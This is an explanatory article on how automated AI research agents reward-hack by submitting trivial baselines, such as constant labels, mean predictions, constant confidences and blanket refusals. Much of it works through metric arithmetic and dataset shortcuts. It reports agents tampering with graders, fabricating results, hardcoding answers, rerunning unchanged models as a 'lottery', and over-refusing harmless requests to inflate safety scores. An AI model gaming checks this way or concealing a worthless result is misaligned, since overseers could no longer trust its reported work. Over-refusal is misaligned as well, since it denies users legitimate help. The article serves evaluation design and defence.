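# Trivial Baseline Exploits as a Signal of Reward Hacking in Automated Research Agents

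## How research agents are scored, and what a trivial baseline is

A trivial baseline exploit is a submission that scores well on a research task but contains none of the research. Suppose someone asks an AI agent for a classifier that labels answers "honest" or "deceptive". The test set holds 1,000 answers, of which 900 are honest. The agent submits a program that labels every answer "honest". Its accuracy is 90%, but it detects none of the 100 deceptive answers.

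That is a good score for lie detection. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 text-based models and 25 years of research. They estimate that when 90% of the items share one label, the average model gets 83.6% right, over six points less than a program that always gives that label. When honest and deceptive statements are equally common, the average model gets 74.4% right, while a constant answer would get 50%. The models therefore have some skill, but their accuracy on the unbalanced data doesn't show it.

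A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, and submits results with little human help. When a person builds a classifier, a colleague can ask how it works before anyone relies on it, but an agent may run a hundred experiments, guided by its score, before anyone looks.

Research agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. In a harder test, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain. But Owen and Bye count open-ended optimisation of a defined metric among the things AI can already do, and trivial exploits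 arise in this kind of work.

### The loop

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project uses a very simple loop, described in the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text kept out of training. The agent keeps the edit if this score improves and reverts it otherwise, with no other criterion. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

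Larger set-ups also have a task, a workspace, an evaluator, repeated submissions and some kind of report. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude in parallel on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with code for training models and working versions of earlier methods. The researchers removed the correct labels from it. An agent could send its predictions to a remote scoring service as many times as it liked and get a score back each time. The agents also posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code.

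Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, add more checks to the same loop. Their agents try to train bad habits, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models. An agent starts from a briefing that names the benchmarks and the model's current score on each. It writes up its proposed method as a short paper before it has any results, and a second AI model reads the code and approves or rejects it. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result to a leaderboard. The loop repeats for up to 48 hours.

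Some runs end in a full research report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents go through six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing their own write-up, in 92 steps on average. Fei and colleagues object to judging such a run by its endpoint alone, because an agent can change the final number without doing the science. Reading the report may not help either, since an agent can describe a method that its own logs show it never ran.

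Work with a numerical score came first because a program can grade the result, so no expert has to read every attempt. Wen and colleagues call such work "outcome-gradable". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Most research on AI capabilities is close to the crisp end, because a team can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has more fuzzy tasks. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests and then debate what the results mean.

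Chen and colleagues chose measurable alignment failures for a similar reason. They add that such work is comparatively safe to hand over because benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than fallible human opinion, determine whether a fix works. That is true only to the extent that the benchmarks are sound. Somebody still has to judge whether a higher score means a better-behaved model, and Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to make that judgement in the early stages of automation while agents raise the scores. A trivial exploit is a case where the score rose and was wrongly judged to mean a better-behaved model.

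### The terms

A **proxy metric** is the number an agent has to raise, used in place of the goal people care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of using unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program, as a proxy for working code. In the opening example, accuracy on 1,000 answers is a proxy for the ability to spot a lie.

**Reward hacking** is getting a high score on the proxy metric without achieving the goal behind it. For example, a coding agent hacks its unit tests if it writes a program that does nothing but recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score alone cannot show whether this has happened, and that one has to know how the agent obtained it.

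A **trivial strategy** produces answers without using the information, method or learning that the task is meant to test. For example, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a weather model for a subtropical city where it snows 25 days a century. The model predicts "no snow" every day and is right 99.93% of the time.

A **trivial baseline** is a trivial strategy that an evaluator runs to learn what score it gets. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes one. Its testbed has agents move code from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL, and one metric compared what the old and new code produced. Two empty outputs counted as a perfect match, and Oracle produced nothing on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code. So the evaluators scored an agent that does nothing, and its empty submission beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

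A **trivial baseline exploit** can be the same program as a trivial baseline, but an agent submits it as though it met the research objective.

People often confuse two trivial strategies that both pick the most common thing. The **majority class** is the most frequent label in a whole dataset, and predicting it everywhere is a constant answer, like "honest" above. The **most common answer** is the most frequent one among the attempts at a single problem, so it can change from problem to problem. For example, a dataset might have ten attempts at each of many mathematics problems. If seven attempts at one problem arrive at 12 and six attempts at the next arrive at 5, the strategy gives 12 for the first and 5 for the second. This strategy requires seeing the attempts, unlike the constant answer, but it doesn't require reading a problem or following a proof.

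The difference matters when repairing a benchmark, because using equal numbers of honest and deceptive items lowers the constant answer's score to 50% but doesn't fix the other exploit. Choosing the most common answer to each problem still does well whenever most attempts at that problem tend to be right. Wen and colleagues' agents found this strategy, rather than a constant label, in their mathematics data.

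A **shortcut** is a pattern that lets a model predict the right label in a dataset without the ability under test. Rogero describes models that learned to find pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

A **benchmark artifact** is a shortcut that comes from the way people built a benchmark. For a task on judging whether code is correct, Wen and colleagues collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. Mixing the models created a shortcut, because the agents worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and which groups were more often right.

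The remaining two terms are checks on whether a gain is real. A **held-out test** uses data kept from the agent. For each of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents and left it out of the briefing. The leading method still beat the untrained model on all ten. But if the hidden data are a random slice of the same collection, 90% of the hidden answers are honest too, so the constant answer scores 90% again. An **out-of-distribution test** is stricter because it uses data from a different source. Loconte and colleagues estimate that lie detectors are 81.7% accurate on a held-out slice and 76.4% accurate on a separate dataset.

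An **ablation** removes or scrambles one ingredient of a method to see whether the result depends on it. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement on flattery, down from 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is plausible but not established that the forum helps. An ablation that blanked out every answer would leave the always-honest classifier's score at 90%, because the classifier ignores what the answers say.

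### Trivial exploits among other reward hacks

Agents can also raise their scores in cruder ways. Li and colleagues sorted the hacks in long machine-learning research runs into eight categories, and the table lists three of them alongside the opening example.

| Hack | What the agent does | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader tampering | Changes the code that computes the score | Write access to that code or something it relies on | Editing the grader to keep the best run instead of the average |
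| Label leakage | Uses held-out data in training, selection or prediction | A route to the held-out data | Adding the test set to the training data |
| Fabrication | Writes down results that no experiment produced | A grader that trusts the agent's files | A fake results file with a perfect score |
| Trivial baseline exploit | Submits a strategy that does none of the intended work | Permission to submit | "Honest" for every item |

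An evaluator can block the hacks in the first two rows with ordinary security, by making the grader read-only and storing the labels elsewhere. Neither measure stops the always-honest classifier in the last row, because it doesn't require changing the grader or seeing the labels of individual test items.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the table suggests. One of Li and colleagues' categories, "skip the work", covers trivial or recycled submissions and fits the last row well. Another covers exploits of what the scoring function measures. In one example, an agent assigned to speed up a language model returned dummy text during the speed test, and throughput rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens (word fragments) a second. This is trivial in the same sense, since the system did none of the work being timed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that falls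 outside the last row. The metric was read-only, so the agents could not tamper with it, but one coding agent wrote memorised answers into its program in all three runs, while another never did. Memorising answers depends on information revealed by a visible scorecard, whereas giving a constant answer requires only a rough idea of which label is more common.

A trivial exploit takes so few steps that the log of a run containing one can look like honest work. The agent loads the data, trains a few models, compares their scores and submits the best. Li and colleagues write of research hacks in general that each one "looks like ordinary progress at the level of individual actions". In the 169 hacked runs they collected, the median run has 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one.

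An agent may also arrive at a trivial baseline without ever deciding to cheat. On lopsided data, a training run can collapse into giving the same label every time, and if that raises accuracy, a keep-or-discard loop keeps it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a related weakness it calls "metric fixation". Adding metrics and notes on why each one mattered made the problem less severe, but the agent never questioned the metric it had. In other cases, the agent plainly knows what it is doing. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 submitted methods. In 26 of the 39, the agent had re-run an unchanged model in the hope that noise would lift the score, which one agent called a lottery in its reasoning.

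An evaluator therefore has to work out how to detect a trivial strategy behind a good score when neither the score nor a clean log shows it, and how to design a task on which such a strategy scores badly. It is harder to tell what the exploit reveals about the agent, because an agent that knew its classifier was worthless and didn't say so would submit the same file and get the same 90% as an agent that never checked.

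## What common metrics award to a constant answer

If a share p of the items is positive, answering "positive" every time has an accuracy of p. For the always-honest classifier, p is 0.9. An agent can learn p without the labels by submitting the constant answer once to a scoring service that returns accuracy.

Other metrics give the same submission very different scores. The table compares three classifiers on the 1,000 answers from the opening example, of which 900 are honest and 100 deceptive. Two are constant, and the third is a length rule that labels every long answer "deceptive". Suppose 80 of the deceptive answers and 180 of the honest ones are long.

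| Metric | Always "honest" | Always "deceptive" | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 with "honest" as the positive class | 0.95 | 0 | 0.88 |
| F1 with "deceptive" as the positive class | 0 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

### Accuracy, chance correction and F1

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. The always-honest classifier gets every honest answer right and every deceptive answer wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, whatever p is. With m classes, a constant answer gets 1/m.

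Cohen's kappa subtracts the accuracy expected by chance, which is the accuracy of assigning labels at random while using each label as often as the classifier did. The formula is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). For a classifier that always outputs "positive", chance is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which equals its accuracy, so kappa is 0. The length rule labels 740 items "honest" and 260 "deceptive". Chance is then 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692) = 0.35.

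AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that give each item a score. It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the positive item has the higher score, with half credit for ties. The 1,000 answers form 900 × 100 = 90,000 such pairs, and a constant score ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A constant answer can score much higher on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). If a share p of the examples are positive, always answering "positive" has precision p and recall 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.95 at p = 0.9 and 0.67 at p = 0.5, so this constant answer scores above 0.5 even on a balanced dataset. The score also depends on which class counts as positive. The always-honest classifier's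 F1 is 0.95 if "honest" is the positive class and 0 if "deceptive" is.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. If a of the n items are positive and the classifier labels c items positive at random, its expected F1 is 2ac/(n(a + c)), which increases with c up to c = n. On balanced data, a coin flip gets about 0.50 and labelling everything positive gets 0.67.

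An agent can reach this constant answer without choosing it. Many classifiers output a probability, and the researcher sets a threshold above which an item counts as positive. Lipton and colleagues show that if the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the F1 it achieves. Suppose a useless classifier gives every item the same probability p, equal to the share of positive items. Its best F1 is 2p/(1 + p), so the best threshold is p/(1 + p), which is below p, and every item clears it. An agent that routinely tunes the threshold of such a classifier to raise F1 will therefore label every item positive.

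In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) say a metric has a "constant baseline" if random labels, drawn without regard to the truth, have the same expected score however many of them are positive. Accuracy and F1 lack this property. The paper proves that balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true labels) have it. The definition excludes labelling everything the same way, but balanced accuracy and kappa still score such labels 0.5 and 0, the same as their expected scores for random labels. The Matthews coefficient becomes 0/0, so its value has to be set by convention.

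The choice of metric can change which system a team ships. Gösgens and colleagues compared six thresholds for a rain forecast at the Yandex weather service. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked two thresholds differently in 96.5% of comparisons. Dry weather was the majority class, so thresholds that seldom forecast rain scored higher on accuracy.

Dropping accuracy altogether would lose a useful property. Gösgens and colleagues also prove that no metric for two classes can have a constant baseline, always rise when a classifier corrects a mistake, and behave like a distance. Accuracy behaves like a distance, which helps when the labels are imperfect. If a classifier disagrees with the labels on 10% of items, and the labels are wrong on 5%, the classifier is wrong on at most 15%. Kappa offers no such simple guarantee. Since the labels in alignment research are often someone's best judgement,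 it seems sensible to report both accuracy and a chance-corrected metric.

### Predicting the mean

When the answer is a number rather than a label, the usual trivial strategy is to predict the mean every time. Suppose the true values are 2, 4 and 9, with a mean of 5. Predicting 5 each time gives squared errors of 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67, the variance of the values.

Predicting the mean gives the lowest mean squared error of any constant, because the error for a constant c is the variance plus (c − mean)². Predicting 4, for example, gives 8.67 + 1 = 9.67. If the metric is average absolute error instead, the best constant is the median, which here is 4. A common way to expose the mean predictor is to report R², defined as 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance), which is exactly 0 for that predictor.

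An informative prediction can still score worse than the mean. Suppose an agent's predictions have the same mean and variance as the true values, and a correlation of r with them. Their mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance, which is lower than the mean predictor's error only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.4, the error is 1.2 times the variance. For a similar reason, in a video task that Li and colleagues describe, a nearly average frame can score better than a genuine prediction that is slightly misaligned. If the agent in the first example multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.4, its error falls to 0.84 times the variance. A legitimate method that scores worse than the mean predictor may therefore need only rescaling.

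### A constant confidence

Researchers also test whether a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. They ask it for a confidence with each answer and compute the expected calibration error, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines as the average gap between the stated confidence and the accuracy of answers given with that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence.

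Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives 70% as its confidence every time. Its accuracy at that single confidence level is 70%, so its calibration error is 0. But its confidence doesn't help distinguish the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones.

A model that uses two confidence levels could also get 70 right. It might assign 95% to 60 questions and get 54 of them right, and assign 45% to the other 40 and get 16 right. It would be five points overconfident at both levels, but a user would still much prefer it, because checking the 40 doubtful answers would find 24 of the 30 mistakes.

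| Metric | Always says 70% | Says 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.27 |

Choosing the constant requires only the model's overall accuracy, which a small validation set can estimate reasonably well. On 200 new questions, the measured accuracy would typically be within about three points of 70%. The calibration error would then be around 0.03 instead of 0, still better than the more useful model's 0.05.

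The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) explains that it measures both calibration and how informative the confidences are. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating easier questions from harder ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the two-level model this is 0.0025 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.1525. For the constant, the first two terms are zero, so the score is 0.21.

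That last term makes raw Brier scores hard to compare. According to *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a constant confidence q from a model with accuracy a has a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). If q stays at 0.9 while accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. Setting q equal to a gives a(1 − a), the score that *PredictaBoard* (2025) reports for a forecaster that always predicts the base rate. At 90% accuracy this is 0.09, which looks excellent if it is compared only with the perfect score of 0.

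The Brier skill score fixes this by comparing a forecast with a naive one, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes. If the naive forecast is the base rate a, the skill score is 1 − (Brier score)/(a(1 − a)). The constant scores 0, and the two-level model scores 1 − 0.1525/0.21 = 0.27.

Research agents already work on this kind of metric. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, lists three benchmarks for a model that conceals its uncertainty, one of which is the calibration error of its stated confidence. An agent could lower that error by training the model to state its average accuracy as its confidence after every answer. The study doesn't report an agent doing this, and the trick would do little for the other two benchmarks.

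### How far above the constant answer is far enough

A random guess is often too weak a comparison. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) used photographs of people's eating environments to predict their answers to six questions, each on a five-point scale. On the first question, the method was right 23.3% of the time, compared with 19.1% for random guessing and 27.2% for always giving the most frequent answer. The method scored lower than that constant answer on two of the six questions, though it scored higher on average, 40.1% to 34.0%.

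Statisticians call the constant answer's accuracy the no-information rate. The *confusionMatrix* function in caret, a widely used package for the R programming language, defines this rate as the share of the largest class in the data and runs a one-sided test of whether the classifier's accuracy is higher.

Suppose a test set has 200 answers, of which 180 are honest, and an agent's classifier gets 184 right. Its accuracy is 92%, while always answering "honest" would score 90% (the no-information rate). The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/200, or 2.1 percentage points, so the classifier is less than one standard error above the constant answer. A classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would get 184 or more right about one time in five. The agent's classifier would need 188 right to beat the constant answer at the usual 5% significance level. With 2,000 items, 92% would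 be three standard errors above the constant answer.

A classifier can fail this test and still have learned something, despite the name. Suppose it labelled only four of the 200 answers "deceptive" and was right about all four. It would also get 184 right. Since only one answer in ten is deceptive, four answers picked at random would all be deceptive less than once in 10,000 tries. So the classifier does detect something, but it misses 16 of the 20 deceptive answers, and its balanced accuracy is 0.6. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily dismiss this weak but real signal as noise, or mistake a classifier with 92% accuracy for a good lie detector.

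### Constant answers to safety tests

Many safety tests are even more lopsided than 90 to 10, because the same response is correct on every item. A jailbreak benchmark, for example, contains harmful requests phrased to get past a model's safeguards, and the model should refuse them all. In the terms used above, p is 1, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

| What the test measures | Constant response | Score | Paired measure | Score on the paired measure |
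|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | Refuse | 100% | Share of harmless requests answered | 0% |
| Share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains | "I don't know" | 100% | Share of answerable questions answered correctly | 0% |
| Share of users' false claims rejected | Disagree | 100% | Share of users' true claims accepted | 0% |

A better metric can't repair a test in which every item has the same correct response. If a system always gives that response, its kappa is 0/0, AUROC has no pairs to compare, and balanced accuracy has only one class to average, so the system scores 100%. The evaluator has to add items on which the constant response is wrong. Averaging the accuracy on the original items with the accuracy on the added items then gives balanced accuracy, and the constant response scores 50%.

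The best published evidence that agents move towards constant responses concerns refusals. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents train a small model, Phi-4-mini, to resist jailbreaks. Each team saw its score on only one benchmark. A separate check rejected any trained model that refused too many harmless requests.

On the HarmBench benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. It behaved almost like a model that refuses everything, yet its benchmark score alone would have put it among the safest.

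The same thing happened in a longer run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B. Twelve agents worked for seven days to improve its score on Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a judge model grades them. Chen and colleagues combined ten kinds of safety failure into one score. The highest-scoring submission got 48.02 but failed the check on refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check got 21.61, and every submission that scored between these two also failed the refusal check. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check.

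The model that scored 48.02 was far from refusing everything. It averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most excessive refusal, against a limit of 1.02. So a modest increase in refusals came with more than double the safety score. An evaluator looking only for models that refuse every request would miss this.

The evidence on abstaining and disagreeing is thinner. Chen and colleagues treat both as risks to guard against. In their briefing for agents working on hallucination, they warn that refusing, hedging or always rejecting a claim can't raise the score. One of the hallucination benchmarks uses a detector to look for claims the source text doesn't support, and also checks that the response is useful. Without the second check, a model could avoid unsupported claims by making no claims.

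For deception under pressure, the study reproduces one proposal by a human researcher and one by an agent, and both address the problem of a model that always disagrees. The human researcher warns that a model trained only to resist pressure might become one that "reflexively contradicts users", and so adds cases in which the user is pushing the model towards the truth. The agent's proposal uses pairs of passages that are identical except for one planted fact. For example, the model should correct a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but carry on when the passage names Canberra. Both proposals use their examples for training, but the agent's pairs would also make a good test, because a model that always objects would get exactly half of the passages right.

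### What chance correction leaves in place

An evaluator can deal with constant and random answers by reporting kappa or balanced accuracy and adding harmless requests to the jailbreak test, because a strategy that ignores the items can't beat the baseline on average. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) generalizes this idea by deriving the best baseline available to a classifier that doesn't use an item's features, so evaluators don't have to invent one for each task. They may still need to check for other trivial strategies.

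Unlike a constant answer, the length rule in the first table does use the items. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 and its kappa is well above 0, even though it does not assess lying at all. The rule scores ten points below the always-honest classifier on accuracy but thirty points above it on balanced accuracy, so correcting for chance makes it look better.

Balancing the dataset doesn't help either. With 500 honest and 500 deceptive answers, and the same share of long answers in each class, the length rule has an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of 0.6. Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of only 74.4% for the average lie detector on balanced data. The length rule still scores well after chance correction because liars in this dataset happen to write more, and the correction removes only the score a classifier would get if its labels were unrelated to the truth.

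Paired safety measures have the same gap. Suppose a jailbreak test has 100 harmful requests about weapons and 100 harmless requests about cooking. A model that refuses whenever a request mentions a weapon gets full marks on both halves. It would also refuse to explain how museums preserve old rifles, and it might help with a harmful request that never names a weapon. The test can detect this only if its harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in every respect except harmfulness.

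Agents can also force their predictions to match the known class balance of the test set, as one of the hacks in Li and colleagues' collection does. If the classifier has no skill, this gains nothing under a chance-corrected metric. If it has some skill but predicts "honest" too often, the adjustment can raise its balanced accuracy without improving how it ranks answers by suspiciousness. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it would stay the same.

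Any metric computed only from the predictions and the true labels gives the length rule the same score as a real lie detector that makes the same mistakes, because their predictions are identical. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to know what the classifier used, or at least find out how well length alone predicts the labels.

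## Shortcuts and artifacts in machine-learning datasets

Researchers ran into problems like the length rule long before they had research agents. In the late 2010s, several groups found that classifiers with high scores on language and medical tests were relying on patterns that had little to do with the ability being tested. They discovered this by hiding part of the input, changing the test data, or checking how well one simple pattern predicted the answers by itself.

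### Rules that pass the usual test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. The paper's example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons appear in the other two corners. The table shows how four possible rules would perform.

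| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures from the same source | Pictures with the shapes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Look at the location | Works | Works | Fails |
| Look at the shape | Works | Works | Works |

The white-pixel rule gives the same answer for every picture, because every picture contains some white. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. An ordinary held-out test couldn't have revealed this reliance on location, since the held-out stars were in the same corners as the training stars.

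Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. Cases like this led psychologists to the rule that one shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher ability if a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machine learning, and recommend testing whether a baseline that can't use the intended features does surprisingly well.

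### The pneumonia detector

The hospital shortcut mentioned earlier comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

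A neural network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. There was a warning sign even without the Indiana data, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, both lower than its score on the two test sets pooled.

Pooling helps because AUROC is based on pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of these pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those right and ties on about another 25%, for half credit, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule, which ignores the X-rays' medical content, and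 it scored 0.861.

The network could easily have learned the same rule. A second network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also revealed the source, so cropping out the token would have fixed very little.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the detector used the source by varying how the pneumonia cases in its training data were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the detector scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. This is better evidence than the original comparison because nothing else about the training sets changed. But the Indiana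 data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop there is less certain than the size of the increase on held-out data.

Researchers soon repeated the mistake with COVID-19. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 detectors were accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from other sources. A network could, for example, learn differences between X-ray machines instead of signs of the disease.

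Testing on a new source doesn't catch every shortcut, however. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. A detector that relies on the tube might pass out-of-distribution tests at every hospital, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Reading only half the question

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each test item. If it does well, the rest of the item wasn't necessary. The method became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral).

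To build SNLI, the best-known dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. The instructions used the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick is neutral.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports results for a simple text classifier trained on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on the other, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

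The workers had fallen into habits, and each habit left words behind.

| Label | Words that signal it | How workers probably produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | Replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | Adding a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denying the activity, or swapping the dog for a cat |

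Neutral sentences also tended to be longer, so a rule based on length would have had some success here too. Some of the words, such as "animals" and "outdoors", were in the example the workers had read.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models benefited from the artifacts by splitting the SNLI test set into items that the one-sentence classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues in the same way would have scored zero on the second group, so the full models were also using the first sentence of each pair.

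Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. The table shows five of their results alongside those of the best full model published at the time.

| Dataset | Majority class | Second sentence only | Best full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SPR (properties of people and things in a sentence) | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
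| SciTail (school science) | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| Add-one (adding or removing an adjective) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| MPE (four captions of one picture) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

The one-sentence model clearly beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it had learned only to give the most frequent label. On Add-one, for example, it scored 85.3%, the same as always giving that label.

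The causes varied as well. In SNLI, "nobody" appeared in 52 of the second sentences that Poliak and colleagues analysed, and all 52 were contradictions. In another dataset, ungrammatical sentences tended to be labelled "not entailed". In SPR, the model could predict that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues accept that this last case draws on real knowledge of the world, though not on the skill of relating two sentences.

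### Changing the test to expose the cue

A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) also removed the shortcut. They studied a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two assumptions connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

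BERT, then a leading language model, got 77% right in its best run, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious, because the test seems to require knowledge that nobody had given BERT. When they gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still got 71%.

The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. The cue was weaker in the test set, at 52%, so BERT must have combined it with others. Niven and Kao found that common words such as "is", "do" and "are" were also somewhat predictive.

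They then added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one. Both versions contain the same two assumptions, so a model that uses only the assumptions gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. On this altered test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The altered test supports this well for the models they trained. But they trained those models on the original items, where the cues worked, so the test doesn't rule out that BERT could have learned the task from better data.

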